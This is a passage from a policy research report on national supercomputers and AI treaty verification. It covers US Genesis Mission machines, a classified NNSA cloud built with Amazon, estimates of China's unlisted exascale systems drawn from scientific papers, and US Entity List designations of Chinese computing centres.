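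| Lux | Oak Ridge | over 4,000 AMD MI355X | running |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | planned |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs | planned |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin, number not announced | due in 2027 and 2028 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, number not announced | due in 2028 |

Lux is the only new Genesis supercomputer in operation. The Department of Energy (2025) planned to have it ready in early 2026, but *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported its opening only on 20 November. Lux had entered the TOP500 list in 14th place on 16 November. The list ranks machines by 64-bit speed, which understates what Lux can do for AI. Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives its theoretical speed as 0.317 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 20 exaflop/s, about 63 times as much, in the 8-bit arithmetic that the laboratory quotes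 for AI training.

Lux handles no classified data, but its security controls permit some US export-controlled data. Half of its time goes to the Genesis Mission and half to paying users, including AMD, which shared the cost of the machine and will find other customers for part of the paying users' half. The smallest purchase would let a customer use 3,200 GPUs for 18 days. A state that had to declare what its machines ran would need information from these customers as well as from its own scientists.

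Argonne's machines would be much larger. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* says that Solstice will have 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and will be the department's largest AI supercomputer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* puts Solstice's planned power at 200 megawatts, nearly seven times what El Capitan draws. The design may have changed since then. In 2026, gentic.news' *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, an AI-written summary of an NVIDIA blog post, described Solstice as having the newer Vera Rubin chips.

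The smaller system, Equinox, is late. NVIDIA (2025) expected it to be available in the first half of 2026, and the department said construction would begin immediately. But Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems*, a web page online in June 2026, describes both Equinox and Solstice as still "in the planning stages". Equinox had apparently not opened by late November, since Amir's report calls Lux the first Genesis supercomputer to go live.

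NVIDIA advertises 2,200 exaflop/s of "AI performance" for the two machines together. This is not comparable with El Capitan's 1.8 exaflop/s, which is for 64-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's figure works out at 20 petaflop/s per chip, which a Blackwell GPU reaches only in 4-bit arithmetic. The number of chips is a fairer guide, and by that measure Solstice would be a little more than twice the size of El Capitan.

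If Argonne completes these systems, most of the department's AI chips will be at laboratories that don't design weapons. An agreement could then leave out the weapons laboratories and still cover the department's largest AI machine. But the Genesis Mission is supposed to link the laboratories, and a model trained at Argonne could later run on a classified computer at Los Alamos, as a commercial model already does.

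### A classified cloud with Amazon

The laboratories no longer do weapons work only on their own supercomputers. On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a classified cloud it had set up with Amazon Web Services. In an ordinary cloud, the provider owns and maintains computers that customers use over a network. NNSA's cloud is authorised to process Restricted Data classified as secret, and NNSA says it is the first cloud the agency has authorised to do so.

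The cloud connects the laboratories that design warheads with the factories that make them. Staff can use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis without keeping separate tools at each site. NNSA will also run Genesis Mission work on it, so the programme now covers both the laboratories' supercomputers and a cloud supplied by a company.

El Capitan is easy to classify in a declaration because the government owns the machine and keeps it at a government laboratory. The cloud is harder to classify because NNSA's announcement does not give its location, size, chip types or hardware owner. An Amazon executive quoted in the announcement refers to "purpose-built government cloud infrastructure". This suggests that the computers are separate from those Amazon rents to the public, but they could still be in a building Amazon owns.

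If the United States declared its laboratories' machines and Amazon reported its own data centres, both might count the classified cloud, or each might leave it to the other. The treaty would need a rule about whether to list chips by owner, user or location.

An exemption would have the same problem. A treaty that exempted weapons laboratories by name might not protect a room at an Amazon site that held warhead designs. If the treaty instead exempted every computer that handled Restricted Data, some of Amazon's chips could leave the declaration as soon as NNSA began to rent them. The amount of exempt computing could also change faster than at a laboratory, because Amazon might be able to reassign computers it already had, while a laboratory has to buy and install a new machine.

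Private companies are also involved in the laboratories' own machines. Venado runs a company's model, and companies can rent time on Lux. CSIS warns that unclassified systems around the weapons laboratories, where staff prepare data or work with AI companies, could become "grey zones". A spy might break into one of these systems to steal a company's AI model and come across information about nuclear work, or the government might mistake the theft for an attack on its nuclear systems. Treaty inspectors at such a site would have to protect the company's trade secrets as well as the state's weapons secrets.

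### What the government publishes and what it withholds

The US government already publishes most of what a basic declaration would contain about its best-known machines. An outsider can calculate the number of chips in El Capitan from its TOP500 entry, which lists 11,340,000 cores, including the processing units in the GPUs. Each of its AMD MI300A chips has 24 CPU cores and 228 GPU units, or 252 in all, which gives exactly 45,000 chips. Los Alamos published the number of each type of chip in Venado and left the figures on its website after the machine had moved to the classified network.

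This openness probably helps deterrence. NNSA describes El Capitan as essential to a credible nuclear deterrent, and other countries are more likely to believe that untested American warheads work if they know how powerful the laboratories' computers are. That reasoning does not apply to the data inside the machines or to every piece of equipment. Information about Lynx is incomplete, and NNSA has said even less about the Amazon cloud. Some of these gaps may have ordinary explanations, such as a contract that is not yet final or a supplier that prefers not to give details.

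The government says much less about what the machines run. It announces topics and successes, such as plutonium ageing and Aires Tide, but in its announcements about these machines it does not report how many hours went to AI. It also does not disclose there whether a weapons laboratory has trained a model on classified data, or how much computation any such training used. Information about the models may be getting scarcer. Los Alamos named o3 in 2025, but a year later Williams did not identify the model behind Aires Tide.

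US law requires some of this to stay secret. A model trained on warhead designs might reveal them to anyone who could query it, so its weights would probably be Restricted Data. It is less clear that the law would prevent NNSA from publishing the percentage of El Capitan's time that goes to AI. A yearly figure would reveal little about any warhead, although frequent updates could show when a laboratory was unusually busy.

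The government could also have machines it has never announced. TOP500 depends on owners to submit their results, so a computer can exist without appearing on the list. The United States has publicised some of the computers on which it does secret work, including Venado and El Capitan, but this does not show that it publicises all of them.

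## How do outsiders know about China's unlisted supercomputers?

Outsiders know about these machines mainly because Chinese scientists publish papers on the work they do with them. Such a paper usually gives the type of processor, the number of processors and the speed the program reached, which is enough to estimate the computing power of the whole machine. Outsiders learned of two exascale computers in 2021, one mostly through papers and the other mostly through talks and unnamed sources. Papers from 2026 describe a third. If the estimates are right, all three are fast enough to rank in the TOP500's top ten, but none is listed.

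### China's withdrawal from the TOP500

China first had the world's fastest computer in 2010, and for some years it traded the lead with the United States and Japan. Between 2017 and LineShine's debut in June 2026, it had no first-place machine. Sources disagree about when it stopped entering machines in the ranking. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) gives 2023, after years of American export controls, while Jon Peddie Research's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* gives 2019. Both could be right if Chinese institutions held back their largest machines first but kept entering smaller ones for a few more years.

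China's largest supercomputers were certainly missing from the TOP500 list by November 2021. The Next Platform, a trade publication about large computers, reported then that two Chinese machines had reached exascale speed on the TOP500 benchmark in March 2021. The official number one at the time, Japan's Fugaku, ran at 0.442 exaflop/s, and either Chinese machine would have been nearly three times as fast.

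Some Chinese systems have remained on the TOP500 list. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 in November 2026, against 163 American ones. One of the few new systems that month belongs to China Telecom's cloud business and uses Chinese processors and accelerators, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). China also ranks its own 100 fastest computers, but that ranking has not shown an exascale system either.

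A machine's absence from the list is poor evidence that it does secret work, because its owner may have ordinary reasons for staying off. One may be the machine time the benchmark takes, since it occupied nearly all of LineShine for four and a half hours. Reuters notes that most of the big American cloud companies don't compete, and quotes Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, who thinks LineShine would not make the top five if those companies competed.

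### Calculating OceanLight's speed from papers

OceanLight, which scientists usually call the new Sunway, is the better documented of the two 2021 machines. It appeared in several papers that year, including the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, which the Association for Computing Machinery awards each year for the best scientific use of a very large computer. Entrants have to show how well their program ran, so they report details that few other scientific papers give about a computer, including how much of the machine they used, at what precision, and how they measured the speed.

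The 2021 weather-modelling paper *Establishing a non-hydrostatic global atmospheric modeling system (iAMAS) at 3-km horizontal resolution* describes the processor as the SW26010 Pro, with six groups of cores. Each group has one managing core and an 8 × 8 grid of computing cores, so the processor has 390 cores, 384 of them computing cores.

A computing core works on eight 64-bit numbers at a time. It can multiply and add in a single step, which counts as two operations per number, and it takes 2.25 billion steps a second. Multiplying these together gives the theoretical peak:

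- One core: 8 × 2 × 2.25 billion = 36 billion FLOP/s
- One processor: 36 billion × 384 = 13.82 trillion FLOP/s
- The whole machine: 13.82 trillion × 107,520 processors = about 1.49 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s

The number of processors comes from the prize-winning paper *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, which describes a simulation of a quantum computer on OceanLight. The paper reports a speed of 1.2 exaflop/s, 81% of the calculated peak of 1.49 exaflop/s. That share is high but believable, because the simulation consists largely of multiplying big arrays of numbers, which processors do efficiently. A reported speed above the peak would have meant that at least one of the figures was wrong.

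The 1.2 exaflop/s was in 32-bit arithmetic, but the peak above is for 64 bits. Many processors are twice as fast at 32 bits, and some descriptions of the SW26010 Pro give it 27.6 trillion FLOP/s at that precision. If they are right, the program reached only 40% of the 32-bit peak.

A later paper, *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025), helps to settle this. It reports a simulation of burning rocket fuel on 98,304 of the machine's processors, which reached 438.9 petaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, or 32.3% of the peak. That implies a peak of 13.8 trillion FLOP/s per processor (438.9 petaflop/s ÷ 0.323 ÷ 98,304), so the processor seems to be no faster at 32 bits than at 64. The same calculation for the paper's 16-bit result gives about 55 trillion FLOP/s.

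Sources disagree on several other points, most of which hardly affect the estimate.

| Point of disagreement | Values given | Effect on the estimated peak |
|---|---|---|
| Number of processors | 107,520, 107,250 or 107,136 | less than 0.4% |
| Number of processors, from the core count in Guo and colleagues | about 102,400 | 5% lower |
| 64-bit speed of a processor | 13.8 or 14.0 trillion FLOP/s | 1.5% |
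| 32-bit speed of a processor | 13.8 or 27.6 trillion FLOP/s | twofold, at 32 bits only |
| Location | Qingdao or Wuxi | none |

The first processor count, 107,520, is probably right. Sunway machines connect their processors in groups of 256, and only 107,520 divides evenly by 256. The trade report's figure of 107,250 may have two digits swapped. *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) gives OceanLight 41.93 million cores, which at 390 per processor also points to 107,520. The two speeds given for a processor seem to differ only in whether they include the six managing cores.

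Guo and colleagues mention 39.9 million cores, or almost exactly 400 groups instead of 420. The operators may have set some groups aside by 2025, or the paper may describe only the part that scientists could book. With 400 groups, the machine still has a peak of 1.4 exaflop/s.

A supercomputer's location would matter a great deal in a declaration, because an inspector would need to know which city to visit and an analyst with satellite images would need to know which building to watch. Morgan puts OceanLight at the national supercomputing centre in Qingdao, but other accounts put it in Wuxi, about 500 kilometres away, where the previous Sunway machine is. Scientists use supercomputers remotely, so they have little reason to mention where the machines are.

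### Weaker evidence for Tianhe-3

Nobody can do the same calculation for Tianhe-3 with the available figures. The evidence that it is an exascale machine comes mostly from talks and anonymous sources in news reports. David Kahaner, who runs an organisation that follows Asian technology, said at a conference in November 2021 that its speed was 1.7 exaflop/s at peak and 1.3 sustained.

Morgan repeats those figures and attributes them to an early version with older accelerators. He says the complete machine followed in Guangzhou in December 2023, with newer accelerators, a peak of about 2.05 exaflop/s and "maybe" 1.57 on the benchmark. He names the chips but doesn't say how many there are, so readers can't calculate the peak themselves. Both pairs of figures imply that the machine reached about 77% of its peak. That is normal for this benchmark, but it is weak evidence that the figures are real,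 because anyone inventing them would also choose a normal ratio.

The Next Platform has acknowledged that there are no official public details about Tianhe-3. Researchers in Guangzhou did announce a machine called Tianhe Xingyi, with double the performance of Tianhe-2, the world's fastest computer from 2013 to 2015. That is only about a tenth of the speed that Morgan reports for Tianhe-3. It is unclear whether Xingyi is a smaller machine or Tianhe-3 under another name, described with deliberate modesty. Outsiders therefore can't be sure which machine an announcement refers to, whereas the serious disagreements about OceanLight are over a few per cent of its size.

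### Machines that came to light in 2025 and 2026

LineShine is a rare test of the publication method, because scientists described it before its owner entered it in the TOP500. In August 2025, Guo and colleagues mentioned adapting their program to an "LS system", which was probably an early part of LineShine. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) gave a full description. It described "the full machine" as 20,480 nodes (separate computers), each with two processors of 60.3 trillion FLOP/s. That comes to a peak of 2.47 exaflop/s. Two months later, TOP500 listed LineShine with a peak of 2.736 exaflop/s, so the estimate from the paper was about 10% too low.

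The method was more accurate than the trade press. The Tom's Hardware article *China plans CPU-only exascale supercomputer with 47,000 domestic processors* called the claims dubious and described the machine as unlikely to be running even five years later. Another, *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer*, put its core count at 2.4 million, about a sixth of the number in the official entry.

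The 10% seems to be missing because the scientists could use only some of the cabinets. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives 256 nodes per cabinet and more than 90 cabinets, and 20,480 nodes would fill exactly 80. He counts 22,680 nodes in the whole machine, which agrees with the official peak and with a later paper, *CerebroSim* (2026). A network diagram that the machine's chief designer showed in June implies 23,552. Even for a computer at the top of a public ranking, the largest node count is 15% above the smallest.

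The April paper also revealed a machine that is not in the TOP500's top ten, which Zhou and colleagues call China's New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS). It has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, or 45,056 in all, about the same number as El Capitan. Each accelerator has a 64-bit peak of 32.7 trillion FLOP/s, for a combined 1.47 exaflop/s. If CNIS reached 65% to 80% of that peak on the TOP500 benchmark, as the leading machines do, it would rank between fourth and sixth.

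CNIS is the more powerful of the two for AI. Its accelerators have a combined 16-bit peak of about 21 exaflop/s, or 21,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 11 exaflop/s that Dongarra calculates for LineShine. Anyone who relied on the TOP500 would therefore know about LineShine but not about CNIS. CNIS uses accelerators, so it would also fall under declaration rules that might not cover LineShine.

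Zhou and colleagues do not give a city, owner or chip maker for CNIS, but they report that its accelerators run software compatible with AMD's. So do the accelerators that the Chinese company Hygon makes for ORISE, an older machine described in *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026). Hygon is therefore a plausible supplier, but this is a guess. *TokaGLINT* (2026), a paper about simulating fusion reactors, refers only to "China's latest heterogeneous supercomputer". That machine matches CNIS in the number of accelerators per node, their speed and memory, and the clock rate of the CPUs, so it is almost certainly the same one.

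CNIS received much more attention in November 2026, when a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize for simulating a molecule that helps bacteria turn nitrogen into ammonia. The official announcement, reproduced in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* (Swayne, 2026), names LineShine and CNIS as exascale computers that the team used. A professional society based in New York thus publicised CNIS, which is missing from the best-known ranking of supercomputers.

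| Machine | Main evidence | 64-bit peak (exaflop/s) | TOP500 benchmark (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | papers | 1.49 | 1.22, unofficial |
| Tianhe-3 | talks and unnamed sources | 1.7, later 2.05 | 1.3, later 1.57, both unofficial |
| CNIS | papers | 1.47 | unknown |
| LineShine | papers, then an official entry | 2.74 | 2.20 |

Companies are building large systems too. In July 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Sugon exhibited the Dawning 8000. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes it as the country's first domestically produced AI cluster with 100,000 accelerator cards. It would have more than twice as many accelerators as CNIS, and nothing published so far connects the two systems.

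*Unfolding an Atomistic World* reports that a smaller system called Tecorigin has a peak of 1.31 exaflop/s, but only in 16-bit arithmetic. With 4,096 accelerators, it is not in the same class as OceanLight.

### What the papers reveal about AI

Scientists were running AI on OceanLight within about a year of its completion. At a computing conference in 2022, a Chinese team presented BaGuaLu, a system for training very large language models on OceanLight. TweakTown's *A new supercomputer can run 'brain-scale' AI, rivaling human brains* reported that the machine had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on more than 37 million cores, which would be about nine-tenths of its total.

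The researchers claimed less. They reported a mixed-precision speed of over 1 exaflop/s with a model of 14.5 trillion parameters, and said the system was capable of training one with 174 trillion. Only a small part of each model's network works on any one piece of text, so the models needed far less computation than their size suggests. BaGuaLu is good evidence that a state supercomputer without GPUs can run AI training across most of its processors, but not that anyone used OceanLight to produce a competitive language model.

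The more recent papers are about AI for science. Guo and colleagues replaced the slowest parts of their flame simulation with neural networks. Zhou and colleagues used 473 million examples to train models that predict the forces between atoms. They trained only their smallest model, which has about a billion parameters, to completion and used the larger ones to test speed.

One such test, 1,000 training steps of the largest model, took about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. At the reported speeds, either machine would finish it in under an hour. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not require a state to report a run that small, but it would if the same test continued for a few hours.

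Papers like these show outsiders that a machine is used for AI training and how fast the training runs, but not what fraction of the year the machine spends on it. A team that trained a model for the government would also have no reason to write a paper about it.

### Why China kept quiet

The Next Platform asked the heads of supercomputing at national laboratories in the United States, Japan and Europe why China had not submitted its supercomputers for listing. They all thought the reason was political, but the publication could not confirm any single explanation. The explanations it reported involve sanctions, prestige and secrecy, and later evidence fits some of them better than others.

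The argument that sanctions explain the secrecy rests partly on timing. In April 2021, a month after the benchmark runs, the United States restricted trade with the institutions and suppliers behind both machines, and a prominent entry in the June list would have drawn more attention to them. But The Next Platform first heard about the results that April, from a contact at a Chinese facility who was unhappy that so much engineering work would go unrecognised. The decision to keep quiet may therefore have come before the April restrictions, although it could still have been a response to earlier ones.

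LineShine's owners published its speed, layout and processor design, but Dongarra notes that they did not say who manufactured the chip or by what process. American officials would want those details if they were choosing the next company to sanction.

The Next Platform's sources favoured prestige as the explanation for the timing. They suspected that China did not want to take first place and lose it to Frontier a few months later. Frontier was late, and Morgan gives its speed when it entered service in 2022 as 1.19 exaflop/s, slightly below both Chinese machines. China could have led the list for well over a year, but decision-makers could not have known that in early 2021. China's return in 2026 also fits this explanation, since its machine went straight to the top. Addison Snell, who heads a firm that studies the supercomputer market, told Reuters he was surprised that China had submitted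 the machine and wanted the recognition.

Goodrich gave a less flattering explanation, that China hopes to convince the world that export controls don't work. That would explain why China showed a machine made with its own chips, but not why it left out CNIS, which apparently also uses Chinese accelerators.

A wish to hide how powerful the machines were is the weakest explanation for leaving them off the list. Chinese scientists published OceanLight's processor type, size and speed in the same year that it stayed off the list. Morgan writes that China "let enough information leak out to US experts", and The Next Platform described the prize papers as a kind of soft announcement. If the government had wanted to conceal the machine, it could have stopped the scientists from competing for the most prestigious award in their field. It may still have wanted to avoid an official statement, which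 foreign governments would find harder to ignore than a paper about quantum circuits.

### What the method can miss

For the machines it does find, the method is fairly accurate but tends to underestimate their size, because scientists report the processors they used and operators seldom give one team the whole computer. Someone with only the BaGuaLu figures or only the 2025 flame paper would have underestimated OceanLight by about a tenth, the same error as for LineShine. CNIS may also have more than the 5,632 nodes that Zhou and colleagues called "the full machine", because they described 20,480 nodes of LineShine the same way, although LineShine has more.

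The sources also contain mistakes. Guo and colleagues swap the results for OceanLight and Fugaku in their introduction but give them correctly in their abstract and table. Morgan gives OceanLight's benchmark speed in petaflop/s instead of exaflop/s, which makes the figure a thousand times too low. An analyst can catch such errors by multiplying out the figures and comparing several papers.

Outsiders can't detect a deliberate exaggeration by checking the arithmetic, since the same authors supply all the numbers. The best protection is an inspection by an outsider. Dongarra, one of the TOP500's organisers, recently inspected LineShine in Shenzhen, according to World Trade Scanner's *China’s LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. For OceanLight, outsiders have to rely on results from several research groups, published over four years, that fit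 the same processor and roughly the same size.

A bigger problem is that papers may not reveal every machine. Scientists used LineShine for 14 entries connected with the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, on subjects such as climate, earthquakes and the brain, so it would have been hard to overlook. A machine that only simulated warheads would produce no such entries. The number of known machines is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't indicate how many others there may be. Papers also can't rule out secret work on the known machines. An operator could give climate scientists half the year and weapons designers the other half, and only the climate scientists would publish.

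A negotiator could still use papers to check parts of a declaration. The description of CNIS covers its chip type, the number of chips and the links between them, which is much of what the draft treaty's register would require. If China signed such a treaty and left CNIS out of its declaration, other parties could cite its own scientists' papers as evidence. But these papers were published when doing so carried no legal risk. If a paper could prove that a state had broken a treaty, the state would have a good reason to review it before publication, and *TokaGLINT* shows how easily authors can describe a computer without naming it.

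## Which Chinese supercomputing institutions does the United States link to weapons work?

Chinese scientists' papers show how large a computer is, but not whether weapons designers also use it. The US government has publicly linked seven of China's national supercomputing centres to military or weapons work, along with the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons, a military university and several makers of chips and servers. The stated reason plainly refers to nuclear explosives for only three of the seven centres, and Washington has published little evidence for any of them.

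All these organisations are on the Entity List, an American register of foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to sell to.

### How the Entity List works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the list. A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add an organisation by majority vote, but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The Department of Energy, which owns the American weapons laboratories, can therefore keep a Chinese supercomputing centre on the list by itself.

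According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", not proof, that an organisation's activities are contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or that there is a significant risk they will be. The organisation need not have broken any law or treaty. China is one of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, and the treaty does not forbid it to simulate warheads.

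A listing restricts trade, but the organisation can keep running its computers. Anyone who wants to supply it with goods covered by US export rules must apply for a licence, even if the organisation is only a middleman in the sale. For the supercomputing centres, the licence requirement covers all such goods, including ordinary ones. Officials may judge applications case by case, start from a presumption of denial, or follow a stricter "policy of denial".

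The government does not consult the public before adding an organisation. In a 2015 notice, it argued that a warning would let the target stock up on American goods or set up new aliases. The published reasons for an addition are usually a few sentences long. In the same notice, the bureau said it could not release details behind the removal of a German company because the committee had drawn on classified and law enforcement information. Additions presumably rest on similar material, so outsiders seldom see the facts behind an accusation.

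### The listings from 1997 to 2021

The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) designs China's nuclear weapons. Thomas Reed, in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*, calls it the equivalent of the American weapons laboratories combined. The Commerce Department included CAEP in the list of "entities of concern" it published in 1997, along with Russia's two warhead design laboratories and nuclear sites in India, Israel and Pakistan. The department said these organisations were developing weapons of mass destruction or the missiles to deliver them.

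The Bureau of Export Administration's *BXA Facts Entities* (1997) names the academy's component institutes, most of them in or near Mianyang in Sichuan. They include the Southwest Computing Center and, in Beijing, the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics. The academy has therefore had its own computing centre for almost 30 years and may not need the national centres for its most secret work. If China has a close equivalent of El Capitan, it could well be there, but the list describes no machines.

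In February 2015 the committee added to its list the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to the Chinese military, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had used American processors and circuit boards to build the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. According to the notice, these machines were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". It gave no details of who used them, how often, or for which calculations. The three centres seem to be on the list because they housed the machines.

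The penalty was fairly mild. Officials would review applications to supply the university and the centres case by case, so they apparently saw room for some legitimate trade. The same notice set a presumption of denial for seven people and businesses accused of supporting the Haqqani network, a militant group. The Guangzhou centre remained under case-by-case review for years, according to a table in the University of Georgia's *Export Control* guidance that includes changes from as late as 2020.

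NUDT lost this treatment in June 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) says the university had kept buying goods under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses not on the list. The alias did little to hide the university's identity, since "guofang keji" is Chinese for "defence science and technology". The committee added the name and addresses to the entry, which now carried a presumption of denial.

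The same notice added five organisations to the Entity List and called Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and NUDT the leaders of China's exascale effort. The notice says that Sugon, a supercomputer maker, had publicly acknowledged military customers and uses, and that an institute of the Chinese military's General Staff owned Jiangnan. CGTN's *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019) reports that Jiangnan designed the main chips of Sunway TaihuLight, then the world's third-fastest computer.

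The other three additions were the chip company Higon, now usually spelled Hygon, and two related businesses. The committee said only that they posed a significant risk, citing Sugon's majority stake in Higon and Higon's stakes in the other two. It did not accuse any of the 2019 additions of nuclear weapons work.

In April 2021 the committee added the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou and three chip designers: Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the same reason for listing all seven, that they had bought American goods for activities that supported China's "military actors", its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The "and/or" means this could be true even if none of the seven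 had ever worked on nuclear weapons. The notice doesn't identify which centre did what, and it applies a presumption of denial to export licence applications for all seven.

### Additions in 2025 and 2026

Later additions are mostly manufacturers and AI developers. In a January 2025 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security added Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research laboratory in Shenzhen, and six other organisations. It linked the group to hypersonic weapons and to software for modelling weapons design and damage, but again did not specify which organisation did what.

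Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) named six subsidiaries of the server company Inspur for helping to develop supercomputers for military use. The parent company had been on the list since 2023. The document also named Nettrix, Suma Technology, Suma-USI Electronics and Henan Dingxin for their part in China's exascale computers and for manufacturing for Sugon. All ten fall under a policy of denial. Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025) says Reuters could not determine whether NVIDIA and AMD were still doing business with the Inspur subsidiaries.

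The March notice also added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a related company for developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". This entry is more relevant to an AI agreement than the older ones about simulation, because AI work was part of the accusation.

Diplomacy has slowed the list's expansion since then. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule extending the controls to affiliates of certain listed organisations, then suspended it in November. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved more than 100 Chinese additions, including the AI company DeepSeek, but that the Trump administration held them back to avoid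 friction with Beijing.

The seven companies added to the Entity List in November 2026 are in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and none is a supercomputing centre. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason as a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. The seven national centres appear to still be on the list.

### China's account and the evidence of mixed use

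China presents its national centres as public facilities for science and industry. Its Foreign Ministry responded to the 2021 listings by accusing Washington of using state power to suppress Chinese technology companies. The state media outlet CGTN called the organisations added in 2019 "new victims". Neither reply addresses whether weapons designers use the machines.

Beijing has also retaliated over a separate American list, which names companies said to belong to China's military industry. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Ministry barred Chinese exporters from sending ten American companies goods with both civilian and military uses. The ten include a shipbuilding-related defence supplier and two rare-earth companies, but no weapons laboratory.

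The research published from LineShine is good evidence for the civilian part of China's account, and so are two addresses on the Entity List. The Guangzhou centre's address is at Sun Yat-sen University, and one of the Zhengzhou centre's is a room in an institute of drug research. This evidence does not rule out military customers.

The best public evidence in the notices of military customers is Sugon's own acknowledgement, but it concerns the general use of the company's computers and provides little evidence about any one centre.

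A more direct account comes from reports of an alleged data theft from the Tianjin centre. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* (Yee, CNN) reports that the centre serves more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies, and that a hacker was trying to sell more than 10 petabytes of data believed to come from it. A group called FlamingChina posted samples in February 2026, which included missile schematics and documents marked secret, according to BGR's *China Just Allegedly Suffered The Biggest Hack In The Country's History*. BGR adds that experts who saw samples thought them genuine, but that no journalist had verified the theft and China had not acknowledged it. An article reposted on arroznegro.club (2026) says several security researchers have since doubted the leak. Even if the leak is real, missile schematics would show that Tianjin did defence work but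 would not show that it simulated warheads.

The evidence about CAEP concerns nuclear weapons more directly. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal examined the academy's procurement documents and research papers. According to Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans*, the newspaper found that the academy had obtained chips from companies such as Intel and NVIDIA at least a dozen times since 2020, through resellers in China. At least 34 of the academy's papers over the previous decade mentioned using American chips, and nuclear experts judged that at least seven of those papers concerned maintaining a nuclear stockpile. According to SAN, many of the chips went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes the modelling of nuclear explosions.

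These purchases show that export controls did not cut the academy off from American hardware, but they are weak evidence of how much computing power it has. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban* identifies the parts as Intel Xeon Gold processors and NVIDIA GeForce RTX graphics cards. The Xeons are ordinary server chips. The GeForce cards are sold mainly for games and can train small AI models, but they are slow in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes them a poor choice for a large weapons simulation. The purchases also do not tie the academy to the national centres, because it could use these parts in its own offices.

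Public evidence that China's supercomputers have military uses is therefore stronger than public evidence that any particular national centre does nuclear weapons work. The American government may know more, but its lists differ on the broader question of which Chinese organisations have military ties. The Wisconsin Project's *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment* compared several of these lists in 2021 and found that only 20 of 86 organisations appeared on all of them. The lists' separate legal purposes may explain some of the difference, but the project also took it as a sign of how hard military ties are to establish.

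### Using the list to check a declaration

If China declared its computers under an AI agreement, American analysts would expect an entry for each of the seven centres and for the weapons academy. A missing entry would give them a reason to ask questions or request an inspection. The list also gives aliases and street addresses, which help when an organisation buys hardware under two names. The Shenzhen centre, for example, has three aliases, including Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center.

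The list works less well for individual machines. The table compares it with the four exascale computers that outsiders have identified in China.

| Machine | Reported host | Is the host on the list? | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | Shenzhen centre | yes, since 2021 | not disclosed |
| Tianhe-3 | Guangzhou centre | yes, since 2015 | probably NUDT or Phytium, both listed |
| OceanLight | a centre in Wuxi or Qingdao | Wuxi yes, Qingdao not in these notices | Sunway designers, listed in 2019 and 2021 |
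| CNIS | unknown | unknown | possibly Hygon, listed in 2019 |

An analyst using only the Entity List would know where to start looking for LineShine and Tianhe-3, but might look in the wrong city for OceanLight and would have no location for CNIS. Addresses also go out of date. The Shenzhen entry dates from 2021, five years before LineShine entered the TOP500, so the machine may be in a different building.

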